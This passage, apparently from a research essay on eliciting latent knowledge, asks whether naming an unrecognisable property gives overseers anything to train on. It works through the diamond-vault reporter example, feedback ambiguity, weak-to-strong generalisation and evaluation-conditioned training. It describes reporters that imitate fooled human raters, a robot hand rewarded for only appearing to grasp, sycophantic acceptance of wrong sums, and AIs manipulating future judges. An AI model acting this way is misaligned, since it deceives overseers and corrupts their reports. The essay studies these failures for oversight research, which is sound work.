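We can use the table as the mapping. To give cell A an odd serial number and leave the rest alone, we find the row marked "yes" and "yes" and set the activation to 4. The model then predicts that the cell is sound, as it should according to the story. Every other intervention works equally well, although the test log contains no serial numbers or dates.

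This mapping would fail a test on new cells, because its table has no row for a fifth cell. But a more powerful mapping could compute the story's variables from whatever information about the input the activations still contain. The mapping would then be doing the computation that, according to the story, the network does.

The usual safeguard is to allow only simple mappings, such as a cut-off at one point along a direction. This excludes the story about serial numbers, because cell C's activation of 3 lies between the odd-numbered cells' activations of 2 and 4. But it would also exclude a true account of any network that stores information in a more complicated way, and nobody has shown that networks store everything simply. The engineers would have to decide which mappings to allow before they looked for the feature that their model uses. If they accepted any mapping that made the interventions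 produce the expected results, almost any feature would count as one the model "uses".

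## Why a name for a property may give nothing to train on

Even if "K" names the material condition, as the engineers hoped, they may still have nothing to train their second model on. That model is meant to answer "Does this cell have K?" at another factory.

The argument for this has three premises:

1. Training favours one behaviour over another only if something scores the two differently.
2. A name for a property does not score anything.
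3. An overseer who cannot recognise the property cannot score answers about it case by case.

If the overseer has no other source of scores, training cannot favour right answers about the property over wrong ones.

The premise about training is close to a definition. When two behaviours get the same score, something other than the score decides between them, such as which is simpler or where training happened to start. The premise about recognition also seems safe, as long as we keep the words "case by case", because the engineers can still score a whole set of answers. They know that 8% of the recorded cells have K, so they could mark down a model that answers "yes" for half of them, although many other properties also belong to 8% of the cells. The premise about names is the easiest to challenge, because "K" comes with a description, and a machine can sometimes apply a description when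 people can't.

### What recognition would add

*Understanding Evans* (Grush, 2018) quotes Gareth Evans's three examples of what would let someone tell an object apart from everything else: perceiving it now, being able to recognise it, and knowing facts that are true of it alone. The engineers have only a fact of the third kind about K, as the London police had about Jack the Ripper. The description "whoever committed these murders" would not have helped an officer pick the Ripper out of a line of ten men. The engineers face the same problem with every cell they have to label in the training data.

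According to Sainsbury, Evans takes recognizing something to be identifying it again, which requires an earlier identification. Sainsbury borrows the philosopher Michael Tye's example of a moth camouflaged on a tree to show how perception can provide that earlier identification. We see only bark until the moth moves, and then we see the moth. The engineers have handled 800 cells with the material condition, but it has never stood out to them from the cells' other properties, and coining a word for it doesn't change that.

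Recognition can be slow. Grush defends Evans against an objection about a tomato seen in an angled mirror. The viewer is wrong at first about where the tomato is, but on Grush's reading she can still think about it, provided she can find out where it really is. Likewise, if the engineers had a chemical test for K that took a month, they could use it to label cells. But they have no way, fast or slow, to tell whether a cell has K without consulting the model.

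"K" can still refer. *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects* (2017) argues that readers have misread Evans's demand for discrimination as an account of how reference gets fixed. The engineers fixed the reference of "K" by stipulation, which required no ability to sort cells, so their success in referring is no evidence that they can sort them.

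### Twenty wrong labels

The owners of the vault can label some scenes themselves. Suppose they train a reporter on 1,000 of these scenes and deduct one point for each answer that disagrees with their label. If all the labels are right, the direct translator, which answers from what the predictor represents, loses no points. Neither does the human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would.

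Now suppose that the video misled the owners in 20 of the scenes, so they labelled those wrongly. The direct translator gives the right answers and loses 20 points. The human simulator makes the same mistakes as the owners and loses none. (If the owners had pressed the wrong button at random, neither reporter could have predicted it, and both would lose 20.)

The owners then call the difference between a safe diamond and one that only looks safe "Q". They go through the 1,000 scenes again and ask whether each one has Q. They have the same videos to go by, so they give the same labels, and the reporters get the same scores. The table includes two other changes the owners might make.

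| Labels for the 1,000 scenes | Points lost by the direct translator | Points lost by the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| all right | 0 | 0 |
| 20 wrong | 20 | 0 |
| 20 wrong, with the question reworded using "Q" | 20 | 0 |
| 5 wrong, after the owners withdraw 15 they now doubt | 5 | 0 |
| all right, because someone who staged the 20 scenes corrected them | 0 | 20 |

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce such errors. The owners could penalise an answer only when they are confident another answer is clearly better, and they could train an AI critic to point out how they might be wrong. They could also look for the few labels that have an unusually large effect on what the reporter learns, and check or discard them. Christiano and colleagues think that an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable with enough care, though this could be expensive.

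These measures reduce the direct translator's disadvantage, but even perfect labels only produce a tie. To break it, the owners need a penalty that favours the direct translator, and a strong enough one could also outweigh some labelling errors. With 20 wrong labels, the direct translator wins if the other reporter's penalty exceeds its own by more than 20/λ, where λ is the weight on the penalty. Christiano and colleagues put finding a suitable penalty ahead of reducing human error, because until it is found nobody can say how many errors are too many. Some other writers regard human error as the main obstacle to training an honest reporter.

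The human simulator scores worse than the direct translator only when somebody corrects the labels using knowledge the observers lacked. A simulator of a more thorough observer might still score as well as the direct translator on those corrected labels.

### What feedback leaves open

Raters often score an AI's behaviour instead of labelling its answers. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out how much such feedback can determine. They start from the premise that people judge what they believe the AI did. In an early experiment they describe, raters watching a video sometimes rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Trainers who knew what the raters believed could have credited the reward to grasping.

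In their theory, the value of a behaviour is a weighted sum of its features, meaning here the properties of the behaviour that people care about. With two features, a and b, this becomes:

value = w_a × a + w_b × b

feedback = w_a × (a as people believe it to be) + w_b × (b as people believe it to be)

Suppose people always judge a correctly but never notice b, so they believe b is 0. The feedback is then just w_a × a. Let the true weights be 1 for a and −5 for b.

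| Plan | a | b | Feedback | True value | Value if w_b were +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| second | 2 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 7 |
| third | 1 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 11 |

The feedback shows that w_a is 1 but fits any value of w_b. An AI that settled on +5 would prefer the third plan, which is really the worst. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of all differences between the true values and the values that the feedback allows, and they prove that

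ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here E turns a set of weights into feedback, Λ turns the same weights into values for the behaviours, and V contains the weights we consider possible. The kernel, ker(E), contains the weights that would produce no feedback. In the example these are (0, w) for any number w, so the ambiguity consists of every multiple of b. Naming b changes neither E nor the kernel.

But people don't have to notice b every time. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, evaluators rate blocks of code and miss a security vulnerability in one of them, so their feedback is compatible with valuing vulnerabilities. Adding another block with a vulnerability they do notice removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss the first one. Similarly, if people saw a plan in which they noticed that a and b were both 1, they would score it −4, which fixes w_b at −5.

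For K, there is no such case until somebody can recognise it. The ambiguity can also disappear if we know how the weights are related. For example, if we knew that people dislike b exactly as much as they like a, we could work out that w_b is −1 without anybody noticing b. But this tells us only how much b matters. The theory assumes that we can measure how much of b each plan has, and the engineers can't measure K. Lang and Forré tentatively propose taking the features from a large pretrained model, in the hope that people's features are weighted sums of the model's. Adding features can't reduce the ambiguity and may increase it, so more feedback might be needed to remove it.

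### Computing whether the description applies

The engineers can try to get labels from the March model. They run the saved copy on each new cell's log, record whether the feature's activation is high, and train the second model to give the same answer. This produces a training signal even though nobody recognises K. So a description may supply scores that the name alone does not, provided a machine can check whether the description applies.

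This signal depends on the activation. Suppose the new factory makes 1,000 cells, of which 80 have the material condition and 10 are sound cells with a loose cable that bends the voltage curve. The activation is high for all 90. A second model that identified the condition perfectly would lose 10 points, while a model that copied the March model would lose none. Training therefore rewards the second model for repeating the March model's mistakes, so the March model has the same role as the people who labelled the vault scenes.

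Contrast-consistent search also used a description that a computer could apply, and it often picked out whichever consistent feature was most prominent. Training a model against a readout of its own activations can change what the readout measures.

### Waiting for consequences

The engineers could instead ship the cells and wait a year to see which fail. In the original record, 80 cells with the condition survived and 46 without it failed, so if the engineers label every failed cell K and every surviving cell not K, 126 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. A model that recognised the condition perfectly would lose 126 points. These errors do little harm if nothing in the log predicts them, because then no other model can be expected to do better.

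But suppose the bench had also recorded gas pressure, which reveals the bad seals behind 40 of those 46 failures. A model that flags cells with either the condition or a bad seal would lose only 86 points, so training would select it. The signal depends on whether a cell fails within a year, whatever the cause, so it tracks K well only while K is the only cause of failure that a model can detect.

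The owners of the vault could have a jeweller examine the diamond every month and use the verdicts to label that month's scenes. The labels would depend on what the jeweller concludes, so a plan that substitutes a fake good enough to fool the jeweller would score as well as one that protects the diamond. The owners would also learn of a theft only after the diamond had gone.

### Letting the model generalise

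Perhaps the model already represents the property, and people need only indicate which one they mean. In that case, imperfect labels might be enough. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this using a weak model in place of the human overseer. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on the correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is

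performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 90%, then a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap.

That is roughly what happened on language tasks when a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. Adding a loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%. Results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task most like judging an AI's behaviour.

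The training signal follows the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, so a student that copied the teacher perfectly would get the best possible training score but perform no better than the teacher. The student does better than its teacher only because it doesn't fit the labels exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations that other researchers have offered: the student may be able to represent more than the teacher, its training may include stronger pressure towards simple solutions, or its training may stop before it has learned the teacher's errors. These help explain why a student doesn't copy its teacher exactly, but they don't guarantee that it learns the intended property instead.

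*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that it matters whether the strong model can already answer correctly. Errors that follow a simple pattern are also a problem, because the student can learn the pattern. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses misleading correlations mathematically, and its formula for the student's error includes a term that grows as the test data become less like the student's training data. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that confident but wrong labels do much more damage when the data change, and that students of weak teachers still fall short of models trained on correct labels. It proposes using a function of a model's activations to select which of the teacher's labels to trust. It is unclear how such a function could be trained to select the right labels for a property that nobody can recognise.

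Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiments may be too easy. First, a strong model may not already represent how a small model goes wrong, but future models will probably represent human judgment very well, so imitating the supervisor will be easier for them. Second, GPT-4's training text contained plenty of human-level work on these tasks, and there may be nothing comparable for knowledge that no human has. K would be an extreme case of this.

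They could also measure their success because they had the correct labels. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, notes that it is hard to verify this kind of generalisation when people don't know the right answers. The engineers could train a second model on doubtful labels and end up with one that recognises K perfectly, but they would have no way to tell.

### Describing a better evaluator

A recent method relies more directly on the model's understanding of a description. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. At deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. They present this partly as a way to elicit latent knowledge. An overseer could use it to refer to a standard that nobody can apply, such as the judgment of an evaluator whom no video could fool.

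One experiment trained a small Llama model on political writing with a strong or moderate slant to the left or right, and each prompt stated the slant. The test prompts asked for unbiased writing. The other experiment trained a small Qwen model to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. Each prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility", which determined the reward the model got for agreeing with a wrong answer. In the test, the suggestibility was 0%, lower than any value in training.

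| Training | Even-handedness in political writing | Wrong sums accepted | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| no description of the evaluator | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| descriptions shuffled at random | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| correct descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| original model, without this training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |

Shuffling the descriptions removed the benefit, so the benefit depended on their meaning. But the original Llama model, when asked for unbiased writing, was more even-handed than any of the retrained ones, although it refused more often. The biased training had lowered its score by about 32 percentage points, and the correct descriptions recovered 15 of them. Llama could evidently follow a request for "unbiased" writing before the experiment. Also, a close relative of the model that wrote the training texts produced the political scores, so Harris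 and colleagues treat them only as evidence of the effect's direction.

The sums are a closer match to the vault because the original model did badly on them too. In six of the nine training runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to use them, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users. But the training signal sometimes favored the truth. When a user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and s points for accepting it, where s was between 0.5 and 1.5, so rejecting it earned more whenever s was below 1. A suggestibility of 0% also continued a pattern the model had seen, and the program awarding the points had the correct answer to every sum. The vault's owners have no evaluator that rewards the right answer in scenes that fool people.

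In this method, the training signal comes from the judgments of the evaluators described in the prompts, but the model's later behaviour depends on how it interprets the new description. If it is asked to satisfy an evaluator whom no video could fool, it might report where the diamond is, or it might imagine a very careful person who checks for every known kind of tampering and answer as that person would.

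### Teaching the overseer

If a chemist identifies the condition and teaches the engineers to recognise it under a microscope, they can label cells themselves. The signal then follows whatever the chemist taught them to recognise. If they learned to look for any badly dried coating, for instance, their labels will include coatings that dried too slowly.

The engineers might instead study the cells the March model flags until they can sort new ones the same way. They would learn to recognize something, but it might be whatever raises the activation, including a loose cable. Their labels would then contain the model's mistakes, which would be harder to spot because the labels came from people. The engineers would need a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as cutting open a few cells on which they and the model agree.

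Teaching may also cost more than training the predictor did, and if human minds are closed to the property, it can't work at all.

### What a name is good for without a signal

Even without a training signal, the engineers can use "K" to ask whether K gets worse in storage or whether the sister plant has it. These questions have answers even if nobody can yet find them, and the word helps engineers at two plants keep investigating the same thing. It also lets them state a discovery, such as that K is a certain state of the electrode.

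The engineers can also use "K" in instructions. If they tell a language model to set aside every cell with K, it disobeys whenever it lets one through, whether or not anyone finds out. But the instruction is an input to the model and does not score its behaviour. A model that could already recognise K and generally did what people meant might carry out the instruction without further training. But it would have learned to follow instructions from cases that people could check, so the engineers would again be relying on it to generalise.

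Finally, the engineers can commit to a later judgment, perhaps by storing a sample of every batch and agreeing to recall any batch in which a future chemist finds K. Christiano and colleagues rely on a similar commitment when they propose that people evaluate "things I don't yet understand" by deferring to wiser versions of themselves. They warn that an AI might find it easier to manipulate those later judges than to do what the judges would want. To prevent this, they would have each possible future judged by someone who does not live in it, so that the AI would gain nothing by making its inhabitants easy to please. The factory could similarly keep the second model away from the stored samples and the chemist's data. If the chemist learns to recognise K, she can label the samples and the engineers can start training.
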